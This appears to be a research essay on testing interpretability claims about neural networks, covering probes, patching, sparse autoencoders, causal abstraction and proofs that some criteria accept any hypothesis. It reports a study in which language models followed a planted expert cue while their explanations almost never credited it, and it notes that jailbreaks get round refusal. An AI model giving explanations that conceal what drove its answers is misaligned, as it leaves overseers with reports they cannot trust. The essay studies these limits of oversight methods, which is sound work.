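# Can the evidence check it? Testing what interpretability hypotheses imply about a model's internals

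## What a claim about a model's internals implies

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. Engineers choose the training procedure and can read every weight, but they can't tell from these alone what steps the trained network takes to answer a question. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps by studying what happens inside the network. Many of its practitioners want to catch problems that ordinary testing can miss, such as a language model that deceives its users.

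Interpretability findings are usually claims about parts of a model, such as that a layer encodes sentiment, that the model uses a certain feature when it refuses a request, or that a handful of components is the circuit for some task. Each claim implies that changing certain things in the network would change certain others. A claim can be true even if no experiment run so far could have disproved it by testing that implication.

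### The basic tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change with every input. Most of the evidence about a model's internals concerns activations.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual kind as a logistic regression on one layer's activations that predicts, for example, a word's part of speech. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

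Researchers test this by overwriting an activation during a run, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and observing what changes downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the model's original performance lost in the first case, and sufficiency as the fraction kept in the second.

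An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a common version that uses a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one. For example, the clean prompt might ask for the capital of France and the corrupted one for the capital of Italy. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but copies in the activations of a few chosen components from the clean run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, those components carried something that matters to the answer. Another advantage is that the network produces the copied value on a real input, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, whereas it may never produce a value of zero.

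A circuit is a part of a network that, according to some hypothesis, produces a given behaviour. A standard example involves two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. In a small two-layer model, one head copies each token's identity into the next position. The other head finds a position where the copied identity matches the current token. In the sequence A B C A B, the current token is the second B. The second head finds the C, because the first B's identity was copied there, and the model predicts C again.

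Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for explanations like this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find better units. It approximates a list of activations h as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the dictionary items and z gives the amount of each, with nearly all entries zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes the entries of z towards zero. Researchers call the items features and label them by looking at the text on which they are active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that this objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. It does not measure whether the dictionary matches the units that the network computes with.

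### From a phrase to a dependence claim

A dependence claim is a statement that something about a model, such as an output or an activation, would change in a stated way if someone changed something else about the model. Most sentences about a model's internals contain at least one dependence claim, but the verbs they usually use make it hard to tell which one.

Writers use claims like "layer 12 encodes sentiment" to cover two different things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The first is about how the activation forms, with the text's sentiment showing up in it. The second is about what the rest of the network does with that activation. A probe gives evidence only about the first, and that evidence is a correlation. For example, a probe trained on film reviews might be detecting the length of the review instead of its sentiment,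 if enthusiastic reviewers write more.

"The model uses the sentiment feature" means that the feature's activation affects the model's output. If the claim is true, replacing the feature's value with the one it takes on a hostile review should make the continuation hostile.

"This is the circuit for the task" implies more. It implies that the task fails without the circuit, that the circuit is sufficient for the task, and, because of the word "the", that no other part of the network would do as well. In *Position*, which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that a typical patching experiment supports only the claim that changing these components shifts the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Changing some other set of components might shift it just as much.

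*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) separates four properties that can be confused: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use, even when an attribution method assigns importance to the component holding that information and disturbing the component changes the output.

Turning a phrase into a checkable claim mostly means specifying what it leaves out. Lee and colleagues want the model, layer, feature and data named. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the unit must be stable, the effects of intervening on it predictable, and the criteria for success or failure clear. "Layer 12 encodes sentiment" might then become "On these 1,000 film reviews, replacing the layer-12 sentiment feature with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment reverses the model's verdict on the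 film at least 90% of the time," which a test could show to be false.

### Two circuits with the same outputs

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It comes from a test that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. Reduce each object to a 0 or a 1 and there are four inputs, A1 to A4, and 16 possible cases. Write same(x, y) for a function that gives 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. Here are two logic circuits for the task:

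- Circuit M: B1 = same(A1, A2); B2 = same(A3, A4); output = same(B1, B2).
- Circuit M*: D1 = same(A1, A2); D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)), which it computes directly from all four inputs; output = D2.

M judges each pair and then compares the judgements. M* also judges the first pair, but nothing downstream reads the result.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so both circuits output 0. They agree on the other 15 inputs too. Suppose we flip the first intermediate value (B1 in M, D1 in M*) from 1 to 0 and let the rest of the circuit run. In M, both intermediate values are now 0, so they match and the output becomes 1. In M*, the output stays at 0. Flipping B1 changes M's output on all 16 inputs, while flipping D1 never changes the output of M*.

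So "the circuit encodes whether A1 equals A2" is true of both if "encodes" means that the information is present, but true only of M if it means that the output depends on that information. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and it can misrepresent the property. D1 carries the information perfectly but fails the second condition, because the output does not depend on that information.

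Geiger and colleagues argue that the difference between M and M* matters even though their outputs never differ, because people rarely want an explanation of one fixed table of inputs and outputs. They want to know what will happen on inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the shape puzzle the way M does, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should manage the same puzzle with arrows, since only the judgement about one pair has to extend to new material. If the child solves it the way M* does, there is no such reason to expect success with arrows.

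Interchange interventions turn the difference between the circuits into a score. Someone who suspects that a system works like M first needs an alignment map, a translation that says which activations stand for which variable of the hypothesised algorithm. Here the obvious map lets D1 stand for B1. The researcher then runs the system on one input, copies in the value of that variable from another input, and checks whether the output is the one M would give after the same swap. The share of successes is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of inputs. M, tested against itself, scores 256 out of 256. M* scores 128, since its output never moves and M's would not have moved either whenever the two inputs agree about the first pair. An IIA of 50% may sound like partial support, but in this case a variable with no influence at all earns it. (A less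 obvious map turns M* into a perfect implementation of M, which is where the proofs in the next section begin.)

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues adapt them to interpretability by asking whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether, for a particular input, changing A would have changed B. Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before it.

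At the level of association, a researcher observes all 16 runs without intervening. In both circuits, a probe on B1 or D1 always recovers whether A1 equals A2. That value is uncorrelated with the output, which is 1 in four of eight runs whether the value is 1 or 0. Observing this variable therefore cannot distinguish M from M*, and it gives no hint that B1 completely controls M's output. Recording the second intermediate value as well would show that B2 tracks the second pair while D2 tracks the final answer, which is a useful clue but does not test what the output responds to.

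At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the first intermediate value to 0 in every run. M's output changes in the eight runs where that value had been 1, and M*'s output never changes. But M outputs 1 in eight of the 16 runs both before and after the intervention, so a researcher who compares only the averages will report no effect. The effect appears when the runs are split by whether A3 equals A4. The share of 1s drops from a half to zero where they are equal and rises from a half to one where they differ.

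A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, the input was 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output was 0. Would the output have been 1 if the first intermediate value had been 0? It would have been for M but not for M*. Anyone can work this out because the full wiring is known and nothing in it is random.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels in a language model with refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not follow that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards). A claim of the third kind,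 a counterfactual, would be about what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable at present. A researcher can easily rerun the prompt with one activation altered, but also has to say what else should stay fixed and show that the altered activation stands for the concept in the claim.

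### Evidence that fits too much

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The outputs of M and M* are an example, and other hypotheses fit them too. The output is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. A circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 therefore also gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, as does one that counts the 1s.

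Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. A quantity is identifiable when, under stated assumptions, the evidence determines the right class, though not necessarily the right member. The classes depend on which tests are available. In their example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

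Eftekharizadeh tested real language models on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked afterwards to explain their answers, the explanations from three of the four models tested credited the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. The process that writes the explanation may not use the cue at all, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. The transcripts would look the same either way, so reading more of them would not show which is happening.

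Unlike underdetermination, which leaves a researcher with too many hypotheses that pass, overdetermination can make a correct hypothesis fail. A result is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so it would still occur if any one of them were absent. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) uses the example of Jane and Julie, who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Under the ordinary "but for" test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither dose passes, because Bob would have died without it, yet both are plainly causes of his death. Ablation applies the same test to a model's components, so it can miss one that contributes to the result.

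In a reductio-style test, the researcher checks how much evidence passing a test provides by applying it to a claim that must be false. If the false claim passes, passing is no evidence for the claims the researcher cares about. For example, M does not compare A1 with A3, but the hypothesis that it does reproduces M's outputs perfectly, so matching outputs cannot be evidence about which inputs M compares.

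Eftekharizadeh ran something similar inside a language model. The study derived a direction from the activations that tracked which option the cue named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Intervening along that direction had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction of matching geometry. The study then repeated the fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not carry the cue's identity. This direction still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which means that most of the apparent evidence about the cue came from the fitting procedure.

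### How a dependence claim escapes checking

There are at least four ways for a dependence claim to come through an experiment without having faced a real test.

There may be no intervention that isolates the variable. According to Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, a method won't recover either one separately, and an edit to what it recovers will change both. SAEs add a more mechanical problem because the reconstruction Dz is never exact. A researcher who edits a feature and replaces h with the new reconstruction Dz′ also deletes the error h − Dz, and the output may be reacting to that deletion. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which leaves the error in place. Sometimes the design of the experiment is at fault. One of Eftekharizadeh's models passed a test for dependence on the cue, but the swap used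 in the test changed both which option the cue named and whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

A rival hypothesis may predict the same result. For example, copying activations from one run into another often changes the output regardless of what they contain, because they come from a different run. Eftekharizadeh proposes repeating the intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks the variable's identity, and counting only the effect beyond the control's as evidence. For a swap between runs, the control might be a donor run with a different cue. This method only addresses rival hypotheses that researchers have already thought of.

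Researchers may choose the translation after seeing the results. They can then fit an alignment map to those results, or change their definitions to match. Lee and colleagues give the example of the widespread claim that networks represent some features as linear directions. Whenever a feature turns out to have another shape, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". Fixing the terms beforehand prevents this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

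Lastly, when a researcher ablates the component that supposedly does the job and the model's behavior doesn't change, a defender may excuse the failed prediction by saying that some unnamed backup must have taken over. This is sometimes correct, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable when the model does use it. (A section below covers backup components.) But if this excuse is always allowed, no ablation can count against the claim.

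Dyrkolbotn's principle is that nobody should dismiss a possible cause as blocked without independent evidence that it was. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's might still have broken the bottle had she missed. The evidence that Billy was only a backup is that his rock never hit the bottle. Applied to networks, this principle would require the defender of a claim to name the backup component and show that it was inactive in the normal run and became active after the ablation. The amended claim then also predicts that ablating both components breaks the behaviour.

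Eftekharizadeh's rule for failed tests is lenient. A failure means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the variable by some route that nobody tested. That seems right as a statement about the model, but it also means that a claim that doesn't specify a route can fail any number of tests without being rejected.

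## Proofs that a criterion accepts any claim

A reductio-style test shows that a criterion accepts one false claim. In a few cases, researchers have proved the stronger result that a criterion accepts every claim of a certain kind. An early, simple proof concerns a method for identifying knowledge in a language model. A later one concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind the IIA score. The map that turns M* into M is a small instance of this later result.

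### Finding what a model knows

A language model sometimes outputs a falsehood even though its activations contain the right answer, for example because it learned to imitate text full of common misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the answer from the activations without using any correct answers for training, since people may not have them for hard questions.

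Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and records the model's activations on each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a probe p whose output, between 0 and 1, should be the probability that a text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

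[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which rules out a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. CCS answers "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model did not drop. They argued that CCS finds knowledge because few other features of a model are likely to be consistent in this way.

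Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have the lowest possible loss while its answers match any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be the value of such a property, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe therefore has a loss of 0, and its answer to every question is h.

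Their second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers with the same loss. The change replaces both of the probe's outputs p with 1 − p on each question where its answer differs from the chosen one. This holds for a corrected version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. So a low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks the truth.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, and a simple linear probe may well be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted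 the reviews perfectly by which word had been added.

A second experiment is closer to what could go wrong in real use, because an opinion is easier to mistake for knowledge than the word "banana" is. The prompt included an opinion of the review, again chosen at random, and attributed it to a character called Alice. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. It had predicted sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, so it can find the right answer when that is the most prominent thing in the activations. But the consistency criterion doesn't explain that success, and someone who lacks the correct answers can't tell from the loss whether CCS has found them or something else.

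### Causal abstraction, step by step

CCS only observes activations. Causal abstraction is a criterion based on intervention, and it might seem harder to satisfy because the hypothesis has to predict what happens when somebody changes the network.

It treats both the hypothesised algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from earlier ones, and an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The circuit M is a causal model, and so is a network, whose variables are its activations. Call the network L and the algorithm H. As Geiger and colleagues set it out, H is an abstraction of L if there is a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

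τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Run(L_i) is the full set of values that L ends up with under the intervention i. So one can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the two routes have to agree. The translations must also reach every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it, so that no part of the algorithm goes untested.

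This leaves open where in the network each variable sits. A *constructive* abstraction gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network for the same-or-different task whose first two hidden units compute max(0, A1 − A2) and max(0, A2 − A1). Both units are 0 if A1 and A2 are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The pair can stand for B1, with the value 1 when the two units are equal and 0 when they are not.

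Trained networks, however, tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Researchers therefore allow an extra step before the grouping, re-expressing each layer's activations h in new coordinates φ(h). The function φ, which is the alignment map in its general form, must be reversible, so that each pattern of activations corresponds to exactly one list of coordinates. To intervene on a variable, the researcher computes φ(h), overwrites the coordinates that stand for the variable, converts back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network carry on. In a network trained on the same-or-different task, researchers found no grouping of the neurons themselves that matched M, but rotating the coordinates was enough to find one.

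Researchers usually write in values that the network itself produces on some input, so each edit is an interchange intervention, or swap. A standard way to find φ is distributed alignment search, which starts from a guess at φ and adjusts it by gradient descent. The training target is the algorithm's output, and φ is adjusted until the network's output after each swap matches it. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps not used in training.

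### Turning M* into M

M* computes D1 = same(A1, A2) but never uses it. Its output is D2, which it computes from all four inputs. Under the obvious map, where D1 stands for B1, M* passed 128 of 256 interchange interventions.

Geiger and colleagues give a different map, in which B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This works because D2 encodes whether the two judgements are the same, so comparing it with D1 recovers the judgement about the second pair. The map is reversible, with D1 = B1 and D2 = same(B1, B2).

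On the earlier input 1, 1, 0, 1, M* computes D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. If we set B1 to 0, both B values are 0, which converts back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so M* outputs 1. M gives the same output after the same change. The outputs match after any swap because M* then outputs D2 = same(B1, B2), which is M's own rule. The IIA rises from 128 to 256 out of 256.

But the intervention on "B1" wrote a new value into D2, the only variable the output uses. It also changed D1, which is still unused. Because the conversion back uses the current value of B2, an instruction to set one variable to 0 became an instruction to set D1 to 0 and D2 to the opposite of B2's current value.

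Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, analyse a nearly identical case with two binary variables, where "set X1 to 0" turns into "copy the current value of Y2 into Y1". They also prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given grouping exactly when it reworks coordinates within each group, and possibly moves them to new positions, without mixing the groups. The map from M* to M mixes D1 with D2, so it has no such guarantee. This result doesn't justify banning all mixing maps, though, because Zaghw and colleagues show that such a map may still preserve the particular abstraction someone has in mind, and the rotation that revealed M in a trained network mixes neurons too.

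### The general theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if nothing restricts φ, a map of this sort exists under quite general conditions. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text qualifies, because every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
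- No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs always give different activations.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable: some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give it, with no tie.
- The network is large enough to host the algorithm. One can assign the algorithm's variables to neurons in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and still have a neuron to spare in each layer.
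- The network solves the task.

If these hold, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, with perfect agreement under every interchange intervention.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. A layer can produce only countably many patterns of activations, while a real number can take uncountably many values, so we can choose φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. Since no layer loses information about the input, each coordinate also determines the value of every variable that the algorithm would have computed by that point, and any coordinate can therefore stand for any of those variables.

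Now suppose we replace one coordinate with its value from another run. The resulting list usually mixes the codes of two different patterns, which never happens in an ordinary run, so φ⁻¹ is not yet defined on it. The codes determine the values of the algorithm's variables after the swap, and hence the algorithm's output. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send the mixed list to a pattern of activations from which the rest of the network produces exactly that output. At least one such pattern exists by the third assumption. Because the network's output varies continuously, patterns close enough to that one give the same output. There are therefore uncountably many suitable patterns, enough to give each of the countably many mixed lists a different one.

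In effect, φ⁻¹ is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. After a swap, the network only has to turn a hand-picked pattern into the desired output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem implies that a network that meets its assumptions implements every algorithm that gives the right outputs for the network's task. If such a network solves the same-or-different task, it implements M, but also the circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and the one that counts the 1s. Interventions were meant to distinguish between hypotheses like these, which predict the same outputs.

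The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second with probability 1 if their weights are random and rounding is ignored. The third can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

### Can anyone find these maps?

Like the theorems about CCS, this one is only an existence proof. No training run could fill in a lookup table with an entry for every possible pair of texts. So Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map to test how well each worked in practice. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and training searches for the best ones to swap. The linear map can rotate or reflect the coordinates. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening it.

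The first test used a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the same-or-different task with each object given as four numbers. With linear maps, M matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. A researcher would normally take this to show where in the network the two judgements are available. With the non-linear map, M matched every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared.

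They then fitted maps to an untrained network of the same kind, whose weights were still random. The most powerful map reached an IIA above 80%, well above the 50% that a variable with no influence scored on the simplified version of this task.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. The information about the first object seems to survive in the trained network, since Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two with the same activations. But some inputs had very similar activations. In the first layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both equality judgements was about a twentieth of the smallest distance between inputs that didn't. The map could memorise 1,000 training swaps, getting more than 99% of them right, but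 with 1,280,000 it never passed 55% even on the training data. Geiger and colleagues remark that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps in these experiments, which is true of this algorithm but not of the others.

Another experiment tested directly whether IIA picks out the right algorithm, using networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. The input is three pairs of objects, and the output is 1 if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both match. One method makes those two "both match" judgements and joins them with "or". A rival method checks whether the second pair matches and whether either of the other pairs does, and requires both. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the variables of the "both match" method in fixed places in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave this method a perfect score and its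 rival about 75%. In a network trained to use the rival method, the rival scored perfectly and the "both match" method about 65%. With the more powerful non-linear map, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which method a network had been trained to use.

The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of small language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though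 less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every snapshot, including those from before then. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also amount to a reductio-style test, because a model with random weights does not identify who is giving what to whom, yet the hypothesis that it does received a nearly perfect IIA.

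### Triviality arguments in philosophy

Philosophers ran into this problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to implement a computation. One early answer required a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states, such that changes in one mirror changes in the other. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such a mapping is far too easy to find. A clock that passes through a long series of distinct states would count as running any program, solely because we can label its first state with the first step of the program's run, its second with the second step, and so on.

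David Chalmers answered in the 1990s with a stricter criterion. He treats the state of a computation as having several components, and requires each component to have its own part of the physical system and the parts to affect one another as the components do. The match must also hold for what would have happened if the states had been different. The clock fails because it has no separate parts for the program's variables and would have ticked the same way whatever their values.

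Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. It meets causal demands of the sort Chalmers made, because each variable has its own coordinates and every swap has the right effect. The theorem relies on the freedom to decide what counts as a part. The coordinates of φ are separate from one another, but each is a function of the whole layer. A defender of Chalmers could reply that these coordinates are not suitable parts. That seems right, but the reply requires an account of which parts are suitable, which amounts to deciding which maps φ to allow.

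### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm. They think this minimal notion is still worth having, because anyone who holds the map φ can control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untried inputs and after further training. For that, the variables have to match what the network itself uses, and a contrived map gives no reason to think they do. They cite work from 2025 in which researchers located variables with linear maps and could then better predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

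An experiment by Sutter and colleagues helps show whether evidence could count against a claim when the map must work on new cases. In their main language-model tests, they tested the map on sentences it had not been trained on, but those sentences could contain names from its training data. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, they could find no map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Requiring new cases therefore does separate a model that has learned something from one that hasn't. But we also have to specify how new the cases must be, since the untrained model passed with new sentences and failed with new names.

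It is less clear whether new cases can distinguish one algorithm from another inside a network that does solve the task. Sutter and colleagues did not repeat the names experiment with rival algorithms, and M* illustrates a possible difficulty. The map that turns M* into M is one short rule rather than a lookup table, and it stays correct on any new input that M* answers correctly. If M* gives wrong answers when the objects are arrows, the prediction from the claim that it follows M is false, and we can reject the claim. If M* gets the arrows right, the claim passes again even though D1 is still idle.

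### Allowing only linear maps

Most published work uses only linear maps, to which the theorem's proof does not apply. This restriction also excludes the map from M* to M, because in ordinary arithmetic same(D1, D2) is 1 − D1 − D2 + 2·D1·D2, and the product term is not linear. The experiment with known algorithms also supports the restriction, since the linear maps ranked the two methods correctly both times, but it covered only one task and two small networks.

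Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and it is sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use an activation's direction to store which symbol appeared and its size to store where in the sequence it appeared. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who search with linear tools would have trouble finding one. A low IIA with a linear map could therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the variable or that it uses the variable in a form the map can't capture.

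A high IIA can be misleading even when the map is linear. *Parasite Features* reports that linear maps can find spurious features, which a later section discusses. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may be learning some of the task itself.

One could compromise by allowing more flexible maps and penalising complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property that the network never computed. According to Sutter and colleagues, that argument was never settled. They list unsupervised probes among the proposed solutions, with CCS as the example.

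*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) relies on other safeguards, which it concedes reduce the problem without removing it: separate groups of low-level variables for each high-level one, a penalty for maps that ignore real causal influence, and interventions on several variables at once. Separate groups would rule out the map from M* to M, because B2 needs both D1 and D2. But requiring separate groups only helps if changing the coordinates first is not allowed. The maps in the theorem already use separate groups of coordinates, and they give the right output however many variables one swaps.

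To make a claim that evidence can refute, a researcher has to specify what kind of map the claim allows. One such claim is that a linear map fitted on one set of names will make this layer follow the algorithm on other names at least 90% of the time. A network can fail this test, but the failure wouldn't refute the looser claim that the network follows the algorithm under some encoding. If the network meets the five assumptions, no interchange intervention can refute the looser claim.

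## Small networks where rival explanations can be counted and compared

The theorem about causal abstraction depends on maps so contrived that no researcher would propose them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether more sensible maps would leave only one explanation. They searched exhaustively through networks of a few neurons, allowing only simple maps, such as one that counts a neuron as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Nearly every network still had many explanations.

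### Counting the explanations

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Explaining it means specifying which simpler logic gates it combines and which neurons compute them.

Some researchers find a circuit and then work out what algorithm it follows, while others start with a plausible algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues automated both approaches.

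Starting from circuits, they tried every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. For each set, they deleted the rest of the network and called the circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer every time. They found 85 perfect circuits, then went through each one layer by layer and listed the gates that matched each neuron's activations. Many neurons matched several gates, so the circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

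Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR. A formula such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" has intermediate values that some neurons might hold. They searched for mappings from these values to neurons, tested each one with interchange interventions, and kept those with an IIA of 100%. They counted only "minimal" mappings, which leaves out some near-duplicates, and found 159, with at least one for each formula.

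They then trained many more networks on various gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

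Training networks to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues kept the layers at three neurons and found that the counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. This fits their expectation that a network computing more gates would use its neurons more efficiently, and it suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity.

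Changes to the training data gave less consistent results. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

They also tried a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, using images from the standard MNIST dataset. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which have just three neurons each, using the earlier layers' outputs as input. This small part had 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of them to the complete earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. They didn't count interpretations or algorithms, though, and the circuits they found may differ only in the last few layers.

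### Which explanations conflict

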